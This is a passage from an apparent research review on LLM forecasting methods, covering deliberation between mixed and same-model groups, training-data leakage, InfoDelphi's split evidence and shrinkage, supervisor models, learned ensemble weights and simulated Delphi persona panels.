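The experiment had no control group in which models revised their forecasts without seeing the other models' forecasts. The second prompt asked each model to "critically review" its own reasoning and to read the others', and a model might improve just by reviewing its own, as people did in some of the human experiments.

The same-model groups partly substitute for a test in which each model reconsiders its forecast alone. Their members went through the same second round and also read two more rationales, but these came from copies of themselves. If a second attempt were enough to produce the gain, these groups should have improved too, and on average they did not. This counts somewhat against the second-attempt explanation, but seeing two copies agree may make a model more confident in a shared mistake, which would hide a benefit from reconsidering alone.

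The control would be easy to add. Each model would receive the second prompt without the passages about other forecasters, along with its own first forecast and rationale. Comparing its revised forecast with the one it makes after reading its peers' forecasts and rationales would isolate the effect of the exchange. Schneider and Schramm always showed probabilities and reasons together, so a further condition could show only the peers' probabilities. Another useful comparison would be the median of six independent forecasts, two from each model.

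### What Claude may already have known

Models may remember the outcomes of past events from their training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Schneider and Schramm write that no leakage was possible because every model's training data ended before the questions were published.

The developers' dates support this for two of the three models. OpenAI's *GPT-5* documentation gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, and Google's *gemini-2.5-pro* documentation gives January 2025. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes training on public internet data "as of July 2025", and the tournament's questions had all resolved by the end of June. Anthropic's developer documentation also gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, but describes the model's knowledge as most reliable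 only up to January 2025. The paper's claim therefore holds for Claude's reliable knowledge but not for its training data.

Leakage could affect the main result as well as the overall scores. Suppose Claude vaguely remembered how a question had turned out and gave a confident forecast, while the other two models disagreed. Claude's forecast would be an outlier, so it would have little effect on the first-round median. After reading Claude's rationale, the other models might move towards its forecast, which would improve the median. In a group of three Claudes, every copy would have the same memory, so deliberation would add little. Leakage could therefore produce a gain in mixed groups but not in same-model groups, which is the pattern Schneider and Schramm found.

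There is no sign that Claude remembered many answers. Its copies had the lowest log loss, but that loss was about 0.44, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability of only 64 percent. GPT-5's copies were not far behind on their own questions. The same pattern could also arise without remembered answers if Claude were the best forecaster of the three and the others learned from it. One could test these explanations by checking whether the mixed groups' gains came from moving towards Claude, and then repeating the experiment on questions that resolve after every model's training has ended.

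### Similar experiments with smaller models

The closest thing to a replication is a study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, published in September 2026. It used small models from the same three companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models chatted to try to reach a consensus, typically in messages of about seven words, without seeing each other's first answers.

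The gain from deliberation on the jar-counting task came from mixed groups. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve significantly for any of the three models. For these groups, the data were four to six times more likely if deliberation had no effect than if it had one, which is better evidence of no benefit than a high *p*-value alone.

They found much the same when the models judged 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had chosen half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The same-model groups judged only 20 of the papers. On those 20, the mixed groups improved significantly (*p* = 0.023) and the same-model groups did not, though the groups of Claudes came fairly close (*p* = 0.098). Like Schneider and Schramm, the researchers did not directly test whether mixed groups gained more than same-model ones.

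The jar experiment also compared seeing other members' guesses with talking to them. Models that saw only the other two members' guesses improved on their first answers, but the groups that talked did better still. Talking therefore seems to add something beyond the numbers, at least for estimating quantities. However, the experiment again did not test models revising alone, and the models that talked had up to ten more turns to think.

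Three copies of Gemini counted disks more accurately than the mixed groups did after deliberating, even though deliberation had not helped the copies. Mixed groups may gain largely because their weaker members learn from the strongest one. Mixing models is still useful when, as here, the strongest model varies by task.

Only the World Cup experiment involved forecasting. It avoids leakage because the models' training data ended months before the tournament and the models had no access to search. The event-by-event figures imply that deliberation improved the combined forecast's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.176, almost the same gain as in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups. The prediction market scored 0.165, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the market and the deliberating models.

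Some of this gain may have been luck. The market's prices implied that about 30 of the 44 favourites would win, and 35 did. Deliberation raised the models' average probability for the favourite from 62.9 to 64.0 percent, and adding the same 1.1 points to every forecast without discussion would have produced nearly half the improvement. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did not form same-model groups for the World Cup, so their evidence that diversity matters comes from tasks involving jars and conference papers, not from forecasts.

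## Splitting the evidence among language models before they deliberate

Schneider and Schramm gave each model different facts, but the facts did not clearly improve any model's forecasts, so sharing them could not help much. Li and colleagues similarly split web search results, rather than condensed comments, among models in a procedure they call InfoDelphi. In the version of their paper dated 3 December 2026, InfoDelphi beat nine other methods on two sets of questions. Much of its lead disappears when the other methods get the same final correction that InfoDelphi uses, and reading each other's reasons added little to the models' accuracy.

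### How InfoDelphi works

The procedure starts with a question and up to 20 search results about it. In the standard setup, three copies of one language model forecast in two rounds:

1. A program ranks the documents with BM25, a common search formula. A document scores higher the more often it contains the question's words, and rare words count for more.
2. All three models receive the top half of the list as shared evidence. The program deals out the other half in turn, like cards, so each of those documents goes to only one model. With 20 documents, ten go to everyone and each model gets three or four of its own.
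3. Each model forecasts alone and writes a rationale that cites its documents.
4. Each model reads the other two rationales, along with the full text of any private document they cite. It does not see the others' probabilities or their yes-or-no answers.
5. Each model gives a new probability, with instructions not to move towards the others just to agree.
6. The program averages the three new probabilities and pulls the result towards 0.30.

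If *m* is the average, the final forecast *q* is

$$q = \begin{cases} 0.30 + 0.8\,(m - 0.30) & \text{if } m \le 0.30 \\ 0.30 + 0.5\,(m - 0.30) & \text{if } m > 0.30 \end{cases}$$

With the anchor at 0.30, the rule moves an average of 0.60 halfway to the anchor, to 0.45. It moves an average of 0.10 only 20 percent of the way, to 0.14. Li and colleagues shrink high averages more because their model was overconfident mainly when it leaned towards "yes". Good Judgment instead made its averages more extreme, since averages of human forecasts tended to be too cautious.

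In one published example, three models forecast whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November 2025. The market opened after the two had met in Alaska on 15 August, so only a further meeting would count. Two of the models took reports of the August summit as evidence for "yes" and forecast 0.97. The third had private documents that described the summit as over, with no new one planned, and forecast 0.03. After the exchange, the first two checked the dates and dropped to 0.07 and 0.08, while the third moved to 0.04. The average was 0.06, which the last step raised to 0.11. No further meeting took place, so a majority vote on the first forecasts would have been wrong.

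*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) had already described a question-answering system that gives each model a different document. Another model summarises the answers, and the original models then revise theirs. InfoDelphi adds the shared half of the evidence, which gives the models some common ground for understanding each other's rationales, and passes on the cited documents themselves.

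Passing on documents may matter a lot, because models are bad at bringing up information that only they have. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that every group member has favour a wrong answer. Groups with the facts split among their members chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single models with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 were right 3.7 percent of the time after an ordinary discussion, and 92.6 percent of the time when every model had to disclose all its information at the start. The models could use the facts once they had them, but they often agreed on an answer before sharing them.

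InfoDelphi forces only part of this disclosure, since a private document never reaches the other models if the model that reads it doesn't cite it. This probably does less harm in forecasting than in a hidden profile, because nobody has arranged the shared documents to mislead and the most relevant documents go to everyone from the start.

### The formula for shared errors

Averaging works better when forecasters' errors are less correlated, and Li and colleagues argue that splitting the evidence lowers the correlation. Write *s* for the weight on shared evidence, *u* for the error that the shared evidence causes and *v<sub>j</sub>* for the error that model *j*'s private evidence causes. Their argument starts from the assumption that each model's total error is

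$$e_j = s\,u + (1-s)\,v_j$$

It also assumes that private errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the shared error, and that all private errors have the same variance. Two models *i* and *j* then have only the term *su* in common, so the covariance of their errors is *s*² times the variance of *u*. Each model's own variance is the sum of a shared part and a private part. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

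$$\text{corr}(e_i, e_j) = \frac{s^2\sigma_u^2}{s^2\sigma_u^2 + (1-s)^2\sigma_v^2}$$

Suppose the shared and private errors have equal variance. If all the evidence is shared, *s* and the correlation are both 1, so averaging removes no error. If half the weight is on shared evidence, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. If no evidence is shared, the correlation is 0.

A fraction of 0.5 means different things in the formula and the procedure. When the program gives all three models the same ten of 20 documents and divides the other ten among them, each model reads about 13 documents, three quarters of which are shared. Li and colleagues work this out in an appendix, assuming that each document adds an independent error and that a model's error is the average over the documents it reads. Under those assumptions, the correlation at the standard setting is 0.75.

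The appendix concludes that splitting reduces the variance of the group's error by 17 percent. However, it compares the split group with three models that all read the same 13 documents. The experiments compare it with models that read all 20. With a variance of 1 for each document's error, the average over all 20 documents has a variance of 1/20, or 0.05. In the split group, each shared document has a weight of 0.075 in the group forecast and each private one only 0.025, so the variance is

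$$10 \times 0.075^2 + 10 \times 0.025^2 = 0.0625$$

Splitting therefore makes the group's error variance 25 percent higher than giving every model all the documents, because each model has less information and the lower correlation between errors doesn't make up for it. Splitting can be more accurate only if the later exchange spreads the private documents, or if models handle long lists of documents badly, for example by letting one vivid article dominate. Both conditions are plausible, but neither follows from the formula.

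### Where the assumptions fail for copies of one model

The assumption that private errors are uncorrelated is the least realistic one. Three copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to interpret text the same way, so they can misread different documents in the same way. One question was whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call. The company's documents use the phrase "Comparable Store Sales", which did not count. All three copies cited documents with the longer phrase and gave a probability of at least 0.94 to an event that did not happen. They hardly changed their forecasts after reading each other's rationales.

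Different documents also often repeat the same news, and a model's general lean towards "yes" affects how it reads both shared and private evidence. This breaks the assumption that shared and private errors are uncorrelated. Closely related models can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two related Llama models were both wrong on one set of questions, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

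Li and colleagues show that if private errors have a correlation of *c*, with equal variances and *s* = 0.5, the correlation between the models' total errors is 0.5 + 0.5*c*. If *c* is 0.8, that correlation is 0.9, compared with 0.5 when *c* is 0. In this formula, splitting still reduces the correlation if *c* is below 1, but the reduction may be small.

Even if the models were different, their errors would not have a correlation of 0 because, as in Spiro's study, all errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. The assumption of equal private variances is more reasonable, because the copies are identical and the program gives them documents of similar relevance.

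### Two sets of questions and nine other methods

The first test set, PolyGym, has 250 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Li and colleagues drew them at random from 13,605 eligible markets, excluding cryptocurrency. The questions resolved between September and December 2025, and 58 (23 percent) resolved "yes". Sports questions make up 106 of the 250. The second set has 231 questions from the public forecasting benchmark FutureX, and these questions resolved between January and June 2026.

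The main runs used gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model whose knowledge ends in August 2025, before any of the questions resolved. Search results could still leak outcomes, because search engines often return recent pages even with a date limit. Li and colleagues removed documents that contained a date after the cutoff, then had another model check for hints about the outcome and drop doubtful cases. They restored a few documents after cutting the unsafe parts and checking them again. They don't claim to have removed every leak, but all the methods used the same documents, so leaks should affect comparisons between methods less than they affect each method's score.

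The table gives the Brier scores. The columns marked "shrunk" show what happens when every method gets InfoDelphi's final correction.

| Method | PolyGym | PolyGym, shrunk | FutureX | FutureX, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model reasoning step by step | 0.2063 | 0.1738 | 0.2611 | 0.2158 |
| Mean of five such runs | 0.1965 | 0.1706 | 0.2713 | 0.2218 |
| Updating on one document at a time | 0.2523 | 0.2025 | 0.3043 | 0.2411 |
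| Prompt based on superforecasters' methods | 0.1937 | 0.1665 | 0.2596 | 0.2146 |
| Seven-step worksheet, three runs | 0.1944 | 0.1693 | 0.2654 | 0.2224 |
| Standard debate, three models | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.2433 | 0.2064 |
| Three forecasts merged by a fourth model | 0.1905 | 0.1670 | 0.2944 | 0.2326 |
| Median of five independent forecasts | 0.1992 | 0.1701 | 0.2888 | 0.2309 |
| Ten forecasts and a supervisor model | 0.1897 | 0.1651 | 0.2764 | 0.2223 |
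| InfoDelphi | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |

Li and colleagues' main comparison is between InfoDelphi with shrinkage and nine other methods without it. On PolyGym, InfoDelphi scored 0.1575 and standard debate, the best of the nine, scored 0.1815. On FutureX, they scored 0.2006 and 0.2433, respectively. The differences between InfoDelphi and all nine methods are statistically significant in both cases.

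Some of these competing methods are weaker than the published methods they are based on. For example, the median of five forecasts is based on Schoenegger and colleagues' crowd of twelve different models, but it uses five copies of one model, so it loses most of the diversity that makes a crowd useful.

### How much the final correction contributes

With the same shrinkage applied to every method, InfoDelphi still has the best score on both sets, but its lead over standard debate falls from 0.0240 to 0.0076 on PolyGym and from 0.0427 to 0.0058 on FutureX. Neither smaller lead is significant. Li and colleagues report this themselves and attribute the advantage to the combination of split evidence and shrinkage. InfoDelphi remains significantly better than four of the nine methods on PolyGym and six on FutureX.

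Li and colleagues chose the shrinkage values after seeing InfoDelphi's results on PolyGym, so its shrunk score there probably slightly overstates its accuracy. FutureX is the fairer test because they used the same values there, and shrinkage helped even more. Shrinkage also helped on both sets when they varied the anchor and the two weights one at a time. The anchor needs to be near the rate at which similar questions resolve "yes". In a simulation with other rates, they found that 30 resolved questions were enough to estimate that rate.

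Without shrinkage, none of the nine methods beat a constant forecast at the base rate. On PolyGym, where the base rate was 23 percent, that forecast would have scored 0.178. The published figures imply that about 35 percent of the FutureX questions resolved "yes", so the same approach would have scored about 0.229 there. A constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.183 on PolyGym and 0.232 on FutureX. Standard debate, the best of the nine methods, barely beat the 30 percent forecast on PolyGym and did worse than it on FutureX.

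InfoDelphi was about 12 percent better than the constant base-rate forecast on both sets, which shows real skill. Its lead over the nine other methods is less impressive because all nine did worse than the constant forecast, and a method that corrects their lean towards "yes" will beat them for that reason alone. InfoDelphi's prompt also tells the models to start from the base rate and to treat general news coverage as weak evidence. Standard debate uses the same first-round prompt, but some of the other methods, such as the seven-step worksheet, have their own, so the wording may account for part of InfoDelphi's lead over those. Comparisons within InfoDelphi are better evidence about the effect of splitting the evidence.

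### Taking the procedure apart

Li and colleagues removed parts of InfoDelphi one at a time and compared the scores without shrinkage. When the three models forecast once from split evidence without communicating, their average scored 0.1698 on PolyGym. With deliberation, it scored 0.1647. The improvement of 0.0051, or 3 percent, is not significant.

This comparison bears most directly on whether deliberation beats averaging, and it provides little support for deliberation. A small benefit is still possible, because 250 questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of this size. Li and colleagues also did not test whether six independent forecasts from split evidence, the same number that the two rounds produce, would have done as well.

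The results on splitting the evidence are harder to interpret because standard debate differs from InfoDelphi in two ways. The models in standard debate read all the documents, and they also see each other's probabilities. Another version of InfoDelphi gave every model all the evidence but kept the probabilities hidden.

| Evidence | Others' probabilities | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Hidden | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
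| All documents to everyone | Hidden | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| All documents to everyone (standard debate) | Shown | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |

On PolyGym, the whole advantage over standard debate came from hiding the probabilities, and also splitting the evidence made no difference. On FutureX, nearly all of the advantage came from splitting the evidence, and hiding the probabilities did almost nothing. This discrepancy may be due to the questions in each set or to chance.

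Hiding probabilities could help by preventing herding. A model that sees only the others' rationales has to judge the arguments, but if it also sees their probabilities, it can simply move towards them. Li and colleagues' main example fits this explanation better than their own, which emphasizes splitting the evidence. The question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" during a television appearance. Two models forecast 0.68 and 0.72, citing an interview in which she had used the word. The third forecast 0.22, arguing that any one word is unlikely to come up in a short broadcast. After the exchange, all three forecasts were between 0.23 and 0.28, and she did not say the word.

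Two models cited the interview, so it must have been in the shared half, which the third model also had. The third model's useful contribution was an argument about base rates, which it could also have made after reading all the documents. In standard debate, the group ended at 0.68 on this question.

An earlier version of the paper presented stronger evidence for deliberation. It used 375 Polymarket questions, showed models each other's probabilities, and gave extreme forecasts more weight instead of shrinking them. In one run, deliberation improved the score from 0.206 to 0.178, while giving every model all the evidence produced 0.193. But three runs of the standard setup averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 run was lucky. Using the average instead reduces the advantage of splitting the evidence from 0.015 to 0.004. Deliberation still seems to have helped, since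 three runs without it averaged 0.208.

The earlier version also tested exchanging numbers without reasons. With split evidence, this scored 0.211, slightly worse than no exchange. This makes sense, because a model that shares only a probability doesn't share what its private document says. A third round of deliberation scored 0.196, worse than two rounds, though both results came from single runs.

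In an August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues write that giving models unique evidence avoids herding and encourages substantive revisions. The December results make that less certain, since on PolyGym the models did just as well with identical evidence and hidden probabilities. The survey's advice to report how much the models' evidence overlaps still makes sense.

Each model in InfoDelphi reads about two thirds of the documents, so the system processes 23 percent less text than the version that gives every model all of them. On PolyGym, InfoDelphi was as accurate as that version and cost less.

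### Why the earlier experiment found no effect

InfoDelphi's results are closer to Schneider and Schramm's than the headline scores suggest. Same-model groups did not gain from deliberation in Schneider and Schramm's experiment, or in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' tests on other tasks. InfoDelphi also uses same-model groups, and their gain from deliberation in the December version was small and not significant.

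The designs still differ in ways that could affect the results. Schneider and Schramm's models had no shared evidence in the distributed condition, received each other's probabilities, and got the others' facts only through rationales. InfoDelphi's models can check the cited documents directly, which should help when a rationale leaves out a date or misstates a figure, as long as the documents contain useful information.

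The documents often do not contain information that helps predict the outcome. One PolyGym question asked whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would be traded before a deadline. No document mentioned a possible trade, and the three models initially put the probability at 0.18, 0.18 and 0.27. Deliberation lowered their forecasts to between 0.12 and 0.14, but he was traded. Schneider and Schramm checked whether their texts were useful by also asking for forecasts without any text. The same check on PolyGym would show how much the models could gain from sharing documents.

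### Different models or different documents

An organiser can also reduce shared errors by using different models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five available models, with at most three forecasts from each. They used 113 questions from the tournament that Schneider and Schramm had used, and gave all the models the same research. They combined the forecasts in a weighted average, without deliberation.

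The best combination used two forecasts from a model with extra training in forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. The best combination without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

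Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain. But using different models has an advantage over giving copies of one model different documents, because another company's model might notice a mistake that all the copies make. For example, three copies of one model may all confuse "Comparable Store Sales" with "Comparable Sales", whatever documents they read.

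An organiser could do both, and Li and colleagues suggest mixed groups as a next step. Schneider and Schramm's four conditions would suit such a test, as long as the documents improve forecasts on their own and the models never see each other's probabilities. The test would also need many more than 250 questions to detect a gain as small as 0.005.

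## Supervisor models and simulated Delphi panels

InfoDelphi uses a fixed program to pass rationales and documents between forecasters. It has no equivalent of a human facilitator, who notices which disagreements matter and asks about them. Two other designs give that role to a language model. In the AIA Forecaster, a supervisor model reads ten independent forecasts and looks up the facts they disagree about. In Scalable Delphi, a mediator model summarises the answers of simulated experts, and the experts then revise their answers.

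### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues published in November 2025, runs a model ten times. Each run searches the news separately and produces a probability with its reasoning. A supervisor model then lists the points on which the runs disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and searches for evidence to settle them. It makes its own forecast and rates its confidence that the change from the mean of the ten is in the right direction. The system uses the supervisor's forecast if that confidence is high, and keeps the mean if it is medium or low.

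They compared this supervisor with two simpler ones on 498 ForecastBench questions. One had to pick the best of the ten forecasts. The other read all ten and wrote a new forecast, but could not search.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a new forecast, no search | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
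| Supervisor with search, used only when highly confident | 0.1125 |

Supervisor models that read ten sets of reasons and then made their own forecast did worse than the mean of the ten forecasts. Alur and colleagues looked at the supervisors' reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. An outlier gets a tenth of the weight in a mean of ten forecasts, but a supervisor may give it far more if the argument for it is striking.

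Only the supervisor that could search beat the mean, by 0.0015, or about 1 percent. Alur and colleagues report no significance test for this gap. The score of a randomly chosen forecast differs by 0.0017 between their two sets of results, which is more than the supervisor's advantage. This difference could be due to chance in which forecasts they drew, or the supervisor could have started from a slightly worse set of ten, in which case its contribution is larger than the table shows.

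The average gain may also reflect a larger effect on fewer questions. If the supervisor overruled the mean on a tenth of the questions, an overall gain of 0.0015 would imply an average gain of 0.015 on that tenth.

Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 0.5, so they extremised them by multiplying the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73). This improved the mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than four times the supervisor's gain. They also report 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor. If both descriptions are right, the supervisor adds nothing once the forecasts are extremised.

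The formula turns a forecast of 0.10 into 0.02, while InfoDelphi's correction turns it into 0.14. The two systems used different models and different questions, and each correction helped in its designers' own tests. An organiser would have to use resolved questions to check whether their own forecasts tend to be too close to 50% or too far from it.

### Did the supervisor deliberate or just search?

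The AIA Forecaster does not meet the definition of structured deliberation, because its ten forecasters never see each other's work and never revise their forecasts. Like structured deliberation, though, it uses disagreement to decide what to investigate. In the tram example, a supervisor could have noticed that Chloe's 0.85 was based only on the airport section and looked up the resolution rule without asking Chloe anything.

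The scores suggest that new evidence improved the forecasts, since the supervisor without search made them worse. But the supervisor with search replaced the mean only when highly confident, while the one without search always replaced it. This caution alone could explain part of the 0.0043 difference between their scores. Testing a supervisor that cannot search but keeps the mean when unsure would separate the two explanations. Another useful control would be to run the same number of extra searches without showing the model where the forecasts disagreed.

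This system as a whole depends heavily on search. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when it made its forecasts, it scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than always forecasting 50 percent.

On older questions, though, extra searches may find the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 percent of their search results contained information from after the cutoff date, often because a web page had been updated. Removing everything their detector flagged barely changed the score (0.1159 to 0.1161), but they ran this check without the supervisor. A leaked outcome is the sort of evidence that would make a supervisor highly confident. If the supervisor's searches revealed the answers to five of the 498 questions, and the mean forecast had a squared error of 0.15 on each, that would produce the entire gain of 0.0015.

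Murphy (2026) made the one outside attempt to use the method, in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*. A final model that could also search received the reasoning from five runs, without their probabilities, and did worse than the simple mean on ForecastBench questions. Murphy calls the experiment brief, gives no scores and does not mention a confidence rule, so it is only weak evidence against the supervisor.

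### One forecaster revising alone

In Murphy's own system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), each forecaster revises its forecast as it works. A model takes up to ten steps on a question, such as running a search or opening a page. At every step it writes down an updated probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system does this in five independent runs and averages their final forecasts in log-odds.

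Murphy tested BLF on 400 past ForecastBench questions, using the benchmark's 100-point index (higher is better). BLF scored 73.8, Cassi's system 70.8, and a baseline of market prices and historical rates 69.9. On market questions, BLF scored 85.2 and the market price 81.5, a significant difference. Because these are backtests, the model's search results could contain information from after the forecast date, and an audit found that about 1.5 percent did.

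Removing the written record of beliefs lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing search lowered it by 4.6. Averaging five runs raised it by only 1.2, so how each forecaster handled its evidence mattered more than combining several forecasters. Searching step by step, instead of sending all the queries at once, raised the score by 3.8 points overall, all of it from questions about data series such as temperatures and share prices. On market questions, sending all the queries at once did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

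One of Murphy's examples shows how averaging can dilute evidence that only one run has found, a situation in which an exchange of reasons ought to help. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run lowered its forecast from 0.65 to 0.28 after finding that the site used static map images, which take a long time to update. The other four runs missed this, and the mean forecast was 0.57. The name did not appear, so the mean's squared error was 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the run that found the static maps.

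Repeated revision can also tie a model to its earlier forecasts. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day while models updated their forecasts on 330 questions. The questions were open-ended, so models had to name possible outcomes and give their probabilities. The outcome GPT-5.5 rated most likely was correct on 24.8 percent of questions. When it forecast each question from scratch, one day before the answer came out, it got 31.2 percent right. Some of that difference may come from working on one question at a time.

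A second test gives more direct evidence of anchoring. Goel and colleagues started several models from the forecasts of the weakest one. By the end, none had recovered to the score for making no forecasts, although some had beaten that score from their own starting points. A model in a deliberating group starts its second round from its own first estimate, so the same anchoring could limit how much it learns from others.

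Goel and colleagues also ran a small trial in which three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 worked through the simulation together, each seeing only the group's aggregate forecast. Their instructions rewarded forecasts that were both accurate and different from the crowd's. Their forecasts still converged, while those of copies working alone drifted apart, and accuracy was about the same in both conditions. This is one trial with one model, but the result resembles what Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues found among students in Zurich, where exchanging estimates reduced diversity and did little for accuracy.

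### Learning weights instead

Organisers who have past forecasts can improve on a simple average without any exchange between forecasters, as Douven's experiment with 15 models showed. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took on the harder question of whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They took the forecasts of 70 models on ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they paired models that were each worse than the group's best.

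For forecasts *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, their most successful rule was

$$f = \min(1,\; w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2)$$

Peng and colleagues learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 turn two forecasts of 0.60 into a combined forecast of 0.48. The rule can therefore correct a shared lean towards "yes" as well as favour the better model. Peng and colleagues report that correcting single models in this way does not generally explain the results.

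With weighted averaging, 28.1 percent of 1,121 weaker pairs matched or beat the best model in their group, compared with 6.2 percent with a simple mean. The weighted average beat both members of the pair 95.7 percent of the time, and the simple mean did so 65.7 percent of the time. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model did not consistently improve the results.

Peng and colleagues also report that 11 of the 16 groups contained at least one successful pair. This is less useful to an organiser, because they identified those pairs from the test results, which nobody has in advance. The rule did especially well on finance questions, but the best single models were easy to beat there, with scores between 0.210 and 0.247, hardly better than always forecasting 50 percent.

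An ensemble's accuracy depends as much on the information its members have as on their weights. When Murphy added two weaker models to BLF, its forecasts on ForecastBench got worse. All three models had the same prompts, tools and search results, and their forecasts were very similar. On 113 Metaculus questions, where their forecasts differed more, adding one of the weaker models improved the log score, but adding the second undid most of the improvement.

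Alur and colleagues had more success combining their system with a very different source, the market price. On 1,610 forecasts about busy prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two, using one learned weight that put about a third on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106. This improved on the market price by about 0.005, three times the gain from the supervisor on its own set of questions.

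### A Delphi panel of personas

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, follow the human procedure much more closely. They write personas, which are descriptions of experts for a model to play. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with a rationale. A mediator model then writes an anonymous summary with the lowest, mean and highest estimates and the main arguments for going higher or lower, but does not recommend a value. The personas revise their estimates, and the final answer is the mean or median.

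The method is meant for quantities that may never be observed, such as the probability that a criminal group with a given AI model can write working malware. One group's success would be compatible with almost any probability. Organisations still need such estimates for risk assessments, but a three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz reran a study of ransomware with GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes, for about $11.

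The researchers can't check these estimates against outcomes, so they tested the panel on a similar task with known answers. They took three public benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, hid one agent's result, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing number. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results. Guessing the mean of the remaining results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

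But these tests used a single round, in which the five personas each answered once and Lorenz and Fritz took the mean. There was no mediator and no revision, so the scores measure the accuracy of the initial average, which deliberation is supposed to improve. Because the true success rates are known, it would be easy to run a second round on the same tasks and check whether the error falls.

The task is also easier than the one the method is meant for. In one rationale, the model interpolated between known results, putting GPT-4o at around 30 percent on the grounds that it was weaker than an agent at 38 percent and clearly stronger than one at 22.5 percent. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate. Estimating what criminals could do with AI models more capable than today's also requires extrapolation.

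Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts with simulated panels. The simulated panels usually came close to the human ones near known baselines but diverged from them on longer extrapolations. In the ransomware study, panelists estimated how many groups would carry out attacks if they had a very capable AI model, from a baseline of 10. The human panel's median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27, and Claude's was 175. Agreement with human experts is only indirect evidence of accuracy. In one of the other studies, two human panels answering the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

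### Why the final spread is too small

Members of human panels bring different training and experience. In simulated panels, researchers try to create similar diversity by instructing models to adopt different personas. In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

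This suggests that each panel settled on its own model's view. If mediation had moved both panels closer to the truth, the gap between them should have narrowed too. The result does not show that different models resist each other's arguments, because GPT-5.1's personas and Claude's were on separate panels and neither model saw the other's estimates.

Write *θ* for the true value, *b* for the error that a model makes whatever persona it plays, and *d<sub>j</sub>* for what persona *j* adds. The estimates of two personas on the same model, and the difference between them, are

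$$x_j = \theta + b + d_j, \qquad x_k = \theta + b + d_k, \qquad x_j - x_k = d_j - d_k$$

The error that the experts share cancels out of the differences between their estimates, so the panel's spread does not reflect it. Mediation then shrinks the remaining differences. A reader who sees five experts within half a point of each other may think the estimate is precise, even though changing the underlying model would move it by more than four points.

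Lorenz and Fritz similarly recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between base models, rather than from the final spread. The personas' stated ranges are not a good substitute, because they contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time in the benchmark tests.

The choice of personas made little difference to the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts in the malware study with five identical "superforecaster" personas, the panel's answers moved by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. An organiser who wants real disagreement would probably do better to put different models on the same panel, as in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups.

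### A correct outlier gives way

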